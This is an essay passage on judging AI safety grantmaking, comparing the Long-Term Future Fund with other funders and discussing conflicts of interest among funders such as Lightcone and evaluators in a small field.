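Funders can look at whether a grantee later finds a job in the field or wins a larger grant. These outcomes are useful evidence, but they partly reflect the same judgement that led to the original grant. Suppose a fund pays someone $40,000 to study AI safety, and a research group then hires her with money from the same few donors. Her new job shows that other people in the field agree with the fund. But a customer's purchase is better evidence of a product's value than her job is of whether her research makes AI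 safer.

The MacArthur Foundation has a different advantage because its nominees have usually done enough to be judged on their past work, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund often paid people before they had done anything in the field. The fund also existed for only nine years, and its applications more than doubled between late 2021 and early 2023, so many of its grantees have had just a few years to produce anything. An early verdict on AI safety grants could be too harsh, as the 2013 verdict on the Thiel Fellowship was, or too kind to people who will soon leave the field.

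Fast Grants had neither prices nor a long record to guide it, but its reviewers agreed on the problem to solve. AI safety evaluators disagree about which research would help at all, as those in different 2025 tracks did over PIBBSS. A quick review can work well when everyone knows what a good answer looks like. Otherwise, a reviewer's judgment after a few minutes' reading mostly reflects the theory of the problem they already hold, and more time may not fix that. Giving budgets to people with different theories makes more sense in AI safety than it did for Fast Grants in April 2020, because researchers do not yet know which theory is right.

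### A small field

Funders and applicants in AI safety often know each other. In 2017 one of the EA Grants assessors was also an applicant. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept him out of discussions of his own application and hid his score from him. It also removed names from all the applications for the first two rounds, and replaced interviewers who had a connection with a finalist. Removing names helps less when only a handful of people work on a topic, because a reader can often guess who wrote the proposal.

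The Long-Term Future Fund's guest manager at first withdrew from every decision with even a small conflict of interest, but later gave this up because the people with the most conflicts often know the most about an applicant, and a committee without them decides more slowly and less well. The final rule was to withdraw if the applicant was a romantic partner, almost always if they were an employer or housemate, and probably if they were a close friend, and to declare any other connection. The guest manager also tried not to become too friendly with grantees. Priestley's subscribers were his friends and judged him well, but they were spending their own money, while a fund that collects donations from strangers also has to answer to those donors.

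Lightcone Infrastructure has several roles in AI safety funding. It runs the platform that will distribute much of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money, and its head, Habryka, was one of the fund's managers. It receives payments on behalf of researchers such as Wentworth. It also receives grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000 for it in 2025, and four Manifund regrantors gave it $135,000 between June 2025 and January 2026.

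Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the closing announcement welcomed this but pointed out that fees are a smaller problem than grantmakers favouring friends and former colleagues, which they may do without any financial gain.

Funders can limit conflicts of interest. Two of the main-track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that was recommended for $1,607,000. Only $46,000 of that came from their track, and the rest came from the freedom track. Publishing the figures by track lets outsiders check such cases, which they cannot do with the MacArthur Foundation's anonymous committee. However, the names of three evaluators are still secret, so the check is incomplete.

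Closeness can also harm applicants unintentionally. Suppose five funders each ask one expert about a good researcher and follow the advice, and any expert has a one in four chance of wrongly advising against her. If they ask five different people, all five funders will turn her down about once in a thousand times. If they all ask the same person, this will happen a quarter of the time. Either way, she would probably take the five rejections as five separate opinions of her work.
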